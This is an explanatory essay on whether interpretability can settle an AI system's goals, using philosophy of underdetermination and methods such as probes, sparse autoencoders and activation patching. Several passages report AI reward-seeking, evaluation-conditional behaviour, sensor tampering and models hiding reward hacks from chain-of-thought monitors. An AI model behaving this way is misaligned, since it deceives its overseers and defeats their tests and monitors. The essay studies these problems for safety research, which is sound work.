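# Can interpretability settle what an AI system's goals are?

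## What does it mean for evidence to leave an AI's goals undecided?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI assistants. Engineers build such a program by starting with a very large adjustable formula, scoring its outputs, and letting an automatic procedure adjust the formula until the scores improve. The finished system may act as if it had a goal, although nobody wrote one into it. That goal matters for safety because it affects what the system will do in untested situations. Behaviour alone is an uncertain guide to the goal, since the same behaviour can serve quite different goals. Many researchers hope that examining the network's internals will settle which goal the system has. Whether it can is partly an engineering question and partly a question about evidence, of a kind that philosophers of science have argued over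 for more than a century.

### An assistant that passes every test

Picture an assistant that has passed every test its developers could think of. It writes code that runs, admits its mistakes and declines dangerous requests. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning: the system attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. Two claims about the finished assistant are then hard to tell apart:

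- H1: it aims to help the user.
- H2: it aims to score well with its grader.

H1 and H2 are both goal hypotheses, meaning claims about what a system is trying to bring about. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts invoices by date. The assistant writes the same correct function under either hypothesis, under H1 because the user needs it and under H2 because the grader runs tests that a correct function passes. The hypotheses predict different behavior only where helping the user and scoring well don't require the same code, as when the tests are so sloppy that a hard-coded answer would pass. If the developers' tests contain no such case, the perfect record supports both hypotheses equally, and another thousand passes of the same kind would not change that.

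H2 is a realistic possibility. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a "reward-seeker" as a model that represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The paper studies checkpoints (saved stages) of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On tests built to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned openly about their graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. More training of the same kind would not necessarily remove reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks, which leaves the training procedure nothing to penalise.

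Considering only two hypotheses is also a simplification. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) sorts the possible goals of a future AI agent into six families, including the goals its developers intended (close to H1), reward itself (H2), and proxies that merely correlated with reward during training. Reward is a candidate because trying to get reinforced is arguably the strategy that training reinforces most. But Kokotajlo points out that most humans do not end up obsessed with their own reinforcement, and that nobody knows how such a goal would carry over to settings where the system will get no reinforcement. Mixtures are also possible, such as a system that pursues one goal in some contexts and another in others.

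The difference between these systems matters because they might not always behave alike. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on how training shapes AI motivations, explains why. A system that wants reward, a system that complies in order to gain power later, and a bundle of habits tuned to the training tasks can all produce the same high-scoring behaviour in training. Once in use, the power-seeker has reason to disable oversight, while the bundle of habits is unlikely to pursue any unprecedented strategy competently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems improve, because a capable system with bad goals may find good behaviour useful.

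### Temporary and permanent ties

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* (Tulodziecki 2025) mentions a case closer to the assistant's, in which the motive for a crime may stay open even after a thorough investigation has established what was done.

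Evidence can fail to decide between two theories for a time or, it seems, permanently. Tulodziecki says the evidence supported the particle and wave theories of light equally for almost a hundred years, until an experiment decided between them. But Newton's mechanics makes exactly the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed, so no observation made inside the universe could show which is true.

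AI research has examples of both. *What goals will AIs have?*, an earlier version of Kokotajlo's list, describes a tiny network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right, so "get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" earned the same scores. To distinguish the two goals, the researchers moved the cheese, and the network went past it to the top right corner.

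Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test to distinguish helpers from reward-seekers. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For a late checkpoint of o3, the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. So behaviour can sometimes distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same results on every ordinary test, without anyone examining the network's internals.

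When Højmark and colleagues instilled only one party's preference, the result was ambiguous, because a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. They therefore used two parties in open conflict. Stating the conflict in the prompt would not have been reliable either, because in some transcripts a model recognised the conflict as a test and sided with users on the ground that graders would reward it. Even with this design, the evidence against H1 leaves a question open within H2. A system may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid modification and keep some other goal intact. Højmark and colleagues observe that both produce the same sensitivity to the grader while oversight is present.

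For a tie that no amount of behaviour can break, the standard result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They had human preferences in mind, but the argument applies to any agent. Grant the observer perfect knowledge of the agent's policy π, that is, of what it does in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R, which captures what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, so that p(R) = π. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative: (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

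(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

In every situation, an agent that competently pursues a goal R acts the same as an agent that has the opposite goal and always does what serves that goal worst. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help much. Each explanation pairs a goal with a way of pursuing it, and the perverse pair takes about as long to write down as the competent one, since it only adds a minus sign to each part. Some degenerate pairs are simpler than either.

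Nobody believes in the perverse agent, which is a fair reason not to read too much into the theorem. Assuming that agents are roughly competent rules it out, but Armstrong and Mindermann's point is that this assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. With such an assumption, the candidates can shrink from every possible reward function to a narrow family. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that if an agent is near-optimal in a precise sense and the workings of its environment are known, its behaviour fixes the reward function except for a term that depends only on the state the agent is in.

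### What a finite set of tests can pick out

Real developers have far less than perfect knowledge of a policy. They have test results. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what follows when the tests are finite and the system can pick up cues that it is under test. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about the system, covering how it would act in every possible interaction. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under a set of tests if

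P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every body of data D that the tests could produce.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that the hypotheses include systems whose behaviour may depend on a cue that accompanies testing, and that at least two hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree on every tested interaction but diverge on others. Under these assumptions, no test in the set can distinguish θ from θ′. This is because the probability of any transcript depends on the evaluator's moves and the system's replies. Both are the same under the two hypotheses, so each transcript is as likely under θ as under θ′. The evaluator can therefore conclude from a passing grade only that the system belongs to the class of systems that would all have passed.

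The theorem is nearly a tautology, because its third assumption is that the rival exists. It is useful because it shows what someone must deny to treat a clean record as proof of good goals. How often real systems meet the assumptions is an empirical question, and Santos-Grueiro offers two illustrations.

In a simulation, agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. The test layouts always have blue guardrails. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another is careful when it detects many guardrails and takes a risky shortcut otherwise. In 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts meant to resemble real use, with guardrails only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of episodes and the second in 48.381%.

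In the other illustration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model to give a "refuse" label when the opening instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. The model switched perfectly on new prompts. About 1,500 training examples were enough, which is evidence against the hope that such conditional behaviour is too contrived for a network to learn. But Santos-Grueiro trained the model to switch deliberately, and when the instructions were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. The experiment shows that such systems can exist, but it provides little evidence about how often ordinary training produces them.

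Better tests still help. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a system's behaviour under test can differ from its behaviour in use: V ≤ √(2I), where V is that difference and I is the amount of information the system's surroundings carry about whether it is being tested or used. If tests looked exactly like real use, then I = 0 and the difference would vanish. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes disturbing a system for a sustained period, then stopping and checking whether it recovers its old conduct without a reminder. It would be compared with a control system that behaves the same in ordinary tests but acquired the behaviour by another route.

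The rivals in this theorem predict different behavior in at least one situation, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's predict the same behavior in every situation. A wider test could therefore separate any given pair in this theorem, but as long as testing is finite, another pair may take its place. H1 and H2 can be either kind of pair, depending on whether the grader would ever reward something that fails to help.

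### What there is to find inside a network

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that new instruments change what counts as observable, so two theories that fit the evidence equally well today may not always do so. One possible reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that at any given time a theory may still have some rival that fits the evidence equally well, even if it isn't always the same rival. Interpretability tools are new instruments in this sense. Santos-Grueiro suggests recording the system's internal states in each test, as well as its inputs and outputs. Two systems that reply identically could then be distinguished if their internal states differed systematically.

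A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a language model, the input numbers represent pieces of text and the output numbers give the probability of each possible next piece. The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same for every input when the system is in use. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes anew for each input. The developer can read every weight and record every activation, but these numbers come without labels explaining what they represent.

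A feature is a pattern or direction in the activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as a language or a tone of voice. A direction defines a weighted sum of the activations. If three activations are 2, 0 and 1, and the direction adds the first to twice the third, the score is 4. A high score means that the input strongly shows the pattern. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that researchers interpret as carrying out a particular function, such as closing a bracket that the text has opened. Researchers have to interpret the numbers to say what a feature stands for or what function a circuit has, because the numbers themselves don't include this information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that works with features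 and circuits, as an attempt to explain behaviour by uncovering the causal mechanisms beneath it.

### From measurements to a goal

Inferring H1 or H2 from recorded activations takes three steps: from measurements to a description of the mechanism, from the mechanism to what it represents, and from the representation to a goal. Højmark and colleagues collect findings from Anthropic's 2026 report on its model Claude Fable 5 that show how much each step adds. Anthropic used probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, and found that the model's internal states differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. When the researchers suppressed a representation of the grader during training, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

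The researchers measured a pattern of activity in the model and a change in its outputs. Concluding that the model aims to please the grader takes three further claims. The first is that the pattern carries information from the task to whatever selects the reply. This is a claim about how the parts fit together, and experiments on small networks have tested whether measurements single out one such description. The second is that the pattern represents the grader. It might instead represent the standard that finished work has to meet, which in training is mostly what the grader checks. The third is that the model, besides representing the grader, aims to please it. A chess player represents the opponent's plans without sharing them, and a helpful assistant could keep track of a grader for harmless reasons.

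Each step relies on a bridge assumption, which links an internal measurement to a claim about meaning or goals. Internal evidence can have three results, depending largely on the state of these assumptions.

In escape, internal evidence favours one goal hypothesis over its rival, and the bridge assumptions have support that does not presuppose either hypothesis. In reduction, the evidence removes some candidates but leaves at least two. Suppose researchers established that no information about being under test reaches the part of the assistant that selects its replies. That would rule out a switch like the one Santos-Grueiro installed, but it would not decide between H1 and a version of H2 in which the system seeks the grader's approval at all times. In relocation, the evidence favours one goal hypothesis only given a bridge assumption that is itself undecided between rivals. If the suppressed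 pattern in the assistant encodes the grader's approval, the finding favours H2; if it encodes the quality of the work, the finding is consistent with H1. When the measurements fit both labels, the choice between goals depends on an undecided choice between labels. The finding may still carry some weight, and probability theory offers a way to calculate how much.

Relocation has a precedent in the history of science. Scientists test a theory together with background assumptions, so when evidence goes against it they can keep the theory and change an assumption. Tulodziecki describes how this can repeatedly restore a broken tie between rival theories, with very different results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws, assumed an unseen planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same approach with Mercury, but searched for the planet they had assumed, Vulcan,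 without success until Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. Similarly, a rival reading of an activation restores the tie only if it predicts something researchers can look for.

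## Why might looking inside a model settle what its behaviour cannot?

Looking inside a model can help decide between goals that fit its behaviour equally well only if two systems can behave alike and still differ internally in a way that bears on what they want. Philosophers argued about whether this is possible long before neural networks existed, mostly in relation to human minds. Much of the case for optimism about interpretability comes from their arguments, as does the most radical objection to it.

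### The same replies from a different process

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever one is asked. He described a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence.

Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies. A team of programmers starts with every conversation that two people could type in an hour, a finite list because English has a finite number of words, and stores those in which the second party always replies sensibly. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can reply sensibly to anything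 the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies belongs to the programmer who thought of them.

The obvious objection is that the machine would be too big to build. On rough assumptions, Block counts 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that he is refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Someone could redefine intelligence as replying sensibly without such an enormous search, but Block points out that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the internal process. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

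An AI assistant with a few trillion weights is far too small to store a table of 10^1500 conversations. Anyone who knows the number of weights can therefore rule out Block's machine without decoding any of them, whereas an hour of conversation could not rule it out.

H1 and H2 both describe a capable system, so they resemble an older example that Block also discusses. One person may wince and groan because they are in pain and have ordinary preferences, while another may do so because they feel nothing and badly want to appear to be in pain. Behaviour depends on several mental states together, and different combinations can produce the same behaviour. The assistant could likewise write correct code because it wants to help, or because it wants to score well and believes that correct code scores well. If researchers can separately examine the states that hold the assistant's aims and its beliefs,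 they might see which combination produces the code.

Not every internal difference matters, though. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make enjoyable films, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks calling them unintelligent for that reason would be chauvinism. Similarly, two assistants might both aim to help but do so through different internal mechanisms. Researchers who find a difference between two models still have to show that it is a difference in goals.

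### How much the interpreter may know

In the 1970s, Donald Davidson used "radical interpretation" to mean working out from scratch what a speaker means and believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* adds that Davidson also let the interpreter know which sentences the speaker holds true, although the interpreter can still observe only the speaker's verbal behaviour.

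Behaviour is hard to interpret because each observation depends on two unknowns. Suppose a speaker calls emeralds "blue". She may believe that they are green and use "blue" to mean green, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has the same structure, with a goal and a planner in place of a belief and a meaning. Davidson's remedy is a principle of charity, under which the interpreter makes the speaker as intelligible as possible. He accepted that rival interpretations would remain, but thought them harmless because they would be equivalent, like Fahrenheit and centigrade readings of the same temperature. H1 and H2 are not equivalent, because they predict different behaviour from the assistant when the tests are sloppy.

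David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, gives the interpreter all the physical facts about an imaginary man called Karl: how he moves, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his whole physical history, and what would have happened had things been different. The interpreter must then "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the mental ones, and was not proposing a practical method.

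On Lewis's account, they do so through six principles drawn from common sense, two of which bear directly on goals. The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action should have the highest expected utility of those open to him, meaning the best average result by his own desires, with each outcome weighted by how likely he thinks it is. Lewis's version of the principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what we think he ought to, given his evidence and training.

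Lewis's preferred method ignores most of these facts and infers Karl's beliefs and desires only from his behaviour and the evidence he has met in his life. It would therefore assign the same desires to two Karls who matched in both respects, whatever was going on in their heads. So an interpreter who can see the internals still needs a bridge assumption, a principle that connects mechanisms to desires. Charity is a poor bridge assumption for an AI system. Crediting the assistant with the goals we think it ought to have would favour H1 before anyone had examined its internals, and allowing for its training could just as easily favour H2.

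### From Karl to an AI system

Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's problem for computers. The interpreter starts from the computational facts, which for a neural network include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. From these, the interpreter tries to work out the system's attitudes, such as its goals and its beliefs about the world. Chalmers's long-term ambition is a "thought log", a running record of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A reliable log of the assistant working on the invoices would show whether it was trying to sort them for the user or to get past the grader. The log would have to do more than list active concepts, since a system can represent something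 without wanting it.

Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody has the full physical facts about a person. Researchers who study people rely on behaviour and an occasional known link between a brain state and an attitude, and they cannot return someone to the moment before a decision and rerun it with one neuron silenced. The developer of an AI system has access to nearly all the computational facts about it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from a company that builds interpretability tools, contrasts this with biology, where scientists work from imperfect measurements and indirect observations. In a neural network, researchers can trace any computation and run as many controlled experiments as their computing budget allows. They can give the assistant the invoice request, record every activation, then restore the same starting state and run it again with one number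 changed.

Access to every number inside a model does not give complete knowledge of it. Chalmers grants that there is no full theory of what gives a system a particular belief or desire, and that no general procedure can work out everything an algorithm will do. Meaning may also depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A speaker there could match a speaker here internally and still refer to a different liquid by "water". If AI systems are like this, what an activation pattern in the assistant represents may depend partly on what the pattern responded to during training. In that case, the evidence should include the training history as well as the weights.

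### Do different reasons leave different traces?

Looking inside a model would help little if the same mechanisms produced both helping people and pleasing the grader. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, an undated post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, gives a reason to expect the mechanisms to differ. ARC considers an AI that chooses actions by predicting what its sensors will show. Suppose the sensors are cameras and a good result is footage of smiling people. An action can produce that footage by making people happy or by tampering with the cameras. In the first case, the predicted footage is consistent because the AI is predicting a coherent world. In the second, it is consistent because somebody designed a convincing fake. Different parts of the AI's reasoning should therefore be responsible for the prediction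 in each case, even though the footage is the same.

ARC hopes to exploit this without having to specify what tampering looks like inside the model. It would only need to detect that something other than the usual mechanism had produced the good-looking prediction. This approach is attractive for goals too, because nobody would need to have labelled a pattern in the model "the grader". It would help most if the assistant had really been trying to help during training and started to game its tests later. If it had been trying to please the grader all along, that would be the usual mechanism, and the method would detect nothing unusual.

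The other worry is whether anyone could find the difference in a reasonable amount of computing time. ARC illustrates it with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, choose a smaller number a, compute aⁿ, divide by n and keep the remainder. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and nearly all other numbers fail for some choice of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every a. A number does this when it has no repeated prime factor and, for each prime p that divides it,

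p − 1 divides n − 1.

A prime meets the condition trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. In the analogy, primes are the cases in which people are really happy, and numbers like 561 are the cases of tampering. Someone who used the test to search for primes with some further, rare property might end up with a list of numbers like 561 instead.

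A better test, the Rabin–Miller test, does show that 561 is not prime. It looks for a number between 1 and n − 1 whose square leaves remainder 1 when divided by n, because no such number exists if n is an odd prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is such a number. But people can know the Fermat test without knowing a better one, and mathematicians had no such test until the 1970s. Similarly, training might produce a predictor that responds to both happy people and faked footage, and developers might have no practical way to tell which of the two it was responding to.

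ARC knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that every known efficient test had failed to tell apart. It still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. This was a rough guess about a claim nobody had yet stated precisely. Even if distinct mechanisms can't always be told apart, interpretability could work on most real systems. But ARC notes that where no efficient test exists, interpretability could not reveal the tampering. Developers would then need some other protection, such as sensors so hard to fool that doing the task is easier.

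The assistant may be an easier case than ARC's predictor, which can miss the difference between happy people and faked footage because both give the same prediction. If an assistant cheats only when the tests are sloppy, something inside it must respond differently to sloppy and strict tests. ARC considers a similar hope, that a system which deliberately tampers must be able to tell tampering from honest success, but regards it as unproven. This internal difference might not show up in ordinary testing. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would hold in its activations, from dormant ones, which it would hold in its weights. A readiness to cheat could stay dormant through every test in which cheating brought no advantage.

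### Could the rivals survive all the facts?

W. V. O. Quine's objection would apply even if researchers had unlimited computing time. He imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and she writes down "rabbit". A second translator writes down "undetached rabbit part". An undetached rabbit part is present whenever a rabbit is, so every occasion that supports the first translation also supports the second. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't help, because the translators can also disagree about the words for "the same as". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. If goals work the same way, there is no fact about which of H1 and H2 is right, and even a complete record of the assistant's activations would not decide between them.

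Noam Chomsky replied that every science is underdetermined in this way. Theories in physics also go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that translation has an extra problem. Once we settle on a physical theory, it fixes the facts about tables and trees, but the two translators could agree on all of physics and still disagree about "gavagai".

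Quine held that there is nothing in linguistic meaning beyond what people could gather from observable behaviour, so the only physical facts he counted as relevant to translation were facts about what speakers are disposed to say. Anyone persuaded by Block's machine or by the person faking pain has a reason to reject that restriction for thought and desire. Rejecting it removes one reason for Quine's conclusion, but does not show that the internal facts pick out a single answer. Lewis was confident that they do, or nearly do. If someone proved that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy all his principles perfectly, he would conclude that some principle was still missing. He called this a credo, and it is more a policy of continuing the search than an argument against Quine. He also accepted a milder indeterminacy, where no interpretation fits perfectly and several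 compromises do about equally well, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The same could easily be true of an assistant trained on a jumble of rewards.

H1 and H2 are mostly the kind of rival hypotheses Chomsky had in mind. When a grader makes a mistake, what the user needs differs from what the grader approves, whereas a rabbit is never present without its parts. The hypotheses therefore differ on what the assistant would do in a situation that could arise, and on what inside it would cause that behaviour.

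### What H1 and H2 predict inside the assistant

If the user in the invoice request wants the oldest invoices first and the grader checks for that order, both hypotheses predict the same code. If H1 is true, the choice of code should depend on a state inside the assistant that tracks what the user needs. The assistant may also represent the grader, but changing that representation while holding the user's need fixed should not change the code. If H2 is true, the choice should depend on a state that tracks what the grader will check, and the user's need should matter only as a clue to what that is.

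Researchers could test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to a network's activations or inputs to see what changes downstream. Suppose they alter the activations so that the assistant represents a grader that wants the newest invoices first, but leave its representation of the user's wishes unchanged. H1 predicts that the code will still put the oldest first, while H2 predicts that the order will flip. If they instead alter the representation of the user's wishes and leave the grader's unchanged, the predictions are reversed. Højmark and colleagues created conflicts between what users and graders want by training models on invented documents. An intervention would create the conflict directly, on a request where the assistant's normal behaviour fits both hypotheses.

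The experiment requires researchers to find the two representations and label them correctly, but more than one description of the circuit may fit their measurements. The experiment also works only if the model has two separate representations. What users needed and what the grader checked nearly always coincided during training, so the model might use a single pattern for both, and researchers could not then change one while holding the other fixed. Even a clean flip in the first test would not rule out H1, because a helpful assistant may assume that users want what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues had to rule out this same explanation.

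## What do interpretability tools measure?

To test H1 against H2 by intervention, researchers have to find a pattern in the assistant's activations and say what it stands for. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post that applies philosophy of cognitive science to the field, calls the pattern the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A vehicle might be a direction in the network's activations, and its content might be a dog's head in a photograph or a grader's approval. Interpretability tools measure vehicles. A person or another model usually supplies the content, for example as a label, a choice of prompts or a written description.

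### The assistant's written reasoning

Reading activations can still be useful when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many current models do. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this chain of thought a boon for safety researchers, but training can change the text without improving the conduct it describes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left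 unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was cheating less, though at the end of the run it still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. It is useful to know if the assistant's reasoning discusses how to satisfy the grader, but the absence of such discussion is weak evidence for H1. That evidence may become weaker still, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

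### Three kinds of causal claim

In *Position* (February 2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" to sort claims about a network's internals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusal?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
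- Counterfactual: when a particular prompt got a harmful answer, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt?

Let y stand for refusal and h for an activation. A test of association compares p(y | h), the probability of refusal given the activation, with p(y), the overall probability of refusal. An intervention measures p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of refusal when researchers set the activation to h̃ themselves. The results can differ because something in an earlier layer might produce both the activation and the refusal, in which case the activation would predict refusal even though changing it would have no effect.

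Evidence on one rung therefore does not establish a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the methods supported. They based this on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use out of habit, so the count is better evidence of loose wording than of mistaken results.

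### Probes

To build a probe, researchers choose a property and label a set of examples for it. As *Conditional probing* (2021) sets out, they fit the probe on one labelled set and score it on another. The assistant's developers might take a few thousand of its past coding attempts, record an activation h from each, and mark whether the grader approved the result. The simplest probe is a weighted sum turned into a probability:

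P(approved | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developers fit the probe by choosing w and b so that the probabilities match the labels. The weights w define a direction, which the developers may be tempted to call the "grader approval" direction.

That name comes entirely from the labels. If, in all these attempts, the grader approved exactly the code that met the user's need, a colleague who marked the same attempts by whether they met that need would produce the same labels, and so the same w. The two developers would give the same direction different names, and a high score on new examples of the same kind would support both names equally.

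A probe's good score is evidence that the information is associated with the assistant's internal activity, not that the assistant uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares a network to a pond after someone has thrown block letters into it. With the right equipment, you might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond neither represents the word nor uses it.

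### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own features, without labels. Its encoder, φ, turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature in a learned dictionary. Its decoder, ψ, multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's number and adds up the results, which should give back something close to a. Training adjusts both to reduce the loss

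E[‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖²] + λ‖φ(a)‖₁,

where E means the average over many activations. The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The other term is the sparsity penalty. It adds up the sizes of the feature numbers and charges λ per unit, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input.

A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation (3, 4) exactly, using 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it exactly, using 5 units of that direction alone, for a penalty of 5λ. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, whether or not (0.6, 0.8) means anything.

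After the features are learned, a person or a language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and writes a label, such as "text about being graded". Researchers can check the label by testing whether it predicts where the feature is active in new text. Joshi and colleagues place both the dictionary and the labels on the association rung, and they note that labels can score well on such checks even when the underlying structure is random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the loss also assumes that networks store concepts sparsely and along straight directions.

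### Changing the activations

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. To run the invoice experiment this way, the developers could give the assistant the request twice, once with a note that the grader wants the oldest first and once with a note that it wants the newest first. They record the activations at some layer in the newest-first run. Then they repeat the oldest-first run and, at that layer, substitute the recorded activations. If the code now puts the newest invoices first, the substitution was enough to change the order. (Researchers who compare the outcome of such a swap with the prediction of a proposed algorithm call it an interchange intervention.)

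This evidence comes from an intervention, and it depends on several human choices. The developers chose two notes that they hope differ only in what the grader wants, but the assistant may again take them as hints about the user's wishes. They also chose the layer and what would count as a changed result. Joshi and colleagues add that a successful patch shows one way to change the behaviour, but doesn't show that the model needs those activations or that no other route exists. Corrupting the activations and checking whether the behaviour disappears partially tests whether the model needs them.

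In steering, a simpler method, researchers replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. They often get v from a pair of contrasting prompts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) derives a direction for "I am being tested" in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by taking the activations on a prompt that announces a test and subtracting those on a matched prompt that doesn't. Even when a direction made this way reliably changes what a model does, it can mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

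Rerunning a neural network with one activation changed shows what that change would have done on that prompt. The developers, however, want to know whether the assistant would have written different code had it believed that the grader wanted the newest first, with everything else the same. The rerun answers this only if the edit changed that belief and nothing else, which the rerun can't show by itself. Joshi and colleagues list when such patching amounts to a true counterfactual among the field's open problems.

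### Tools that answer in words

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about activations, which requires examples with known answers. In one dataset that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, a conversation starts with an instruction to bring up quantum mechanics. The oracle receives an activation from later in the conversation and a question about how the assistant is behaving, and is trained to give the answer that matches the instruction. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers about a model's goals, so an oracle that answers questions about them is extrapolating from easier questions.

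The wording of a question can affect an oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded their questions slightly, their oracles' scores changed by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers blame this partly on the oracles' minimal training, but any oracle could also guess a plausible answer from a question such as "Is the assistant trying to please its grader?"

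A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without any question to answer. It consists of two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and has to reproduce the activation. If h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction, the training error is

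L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²].

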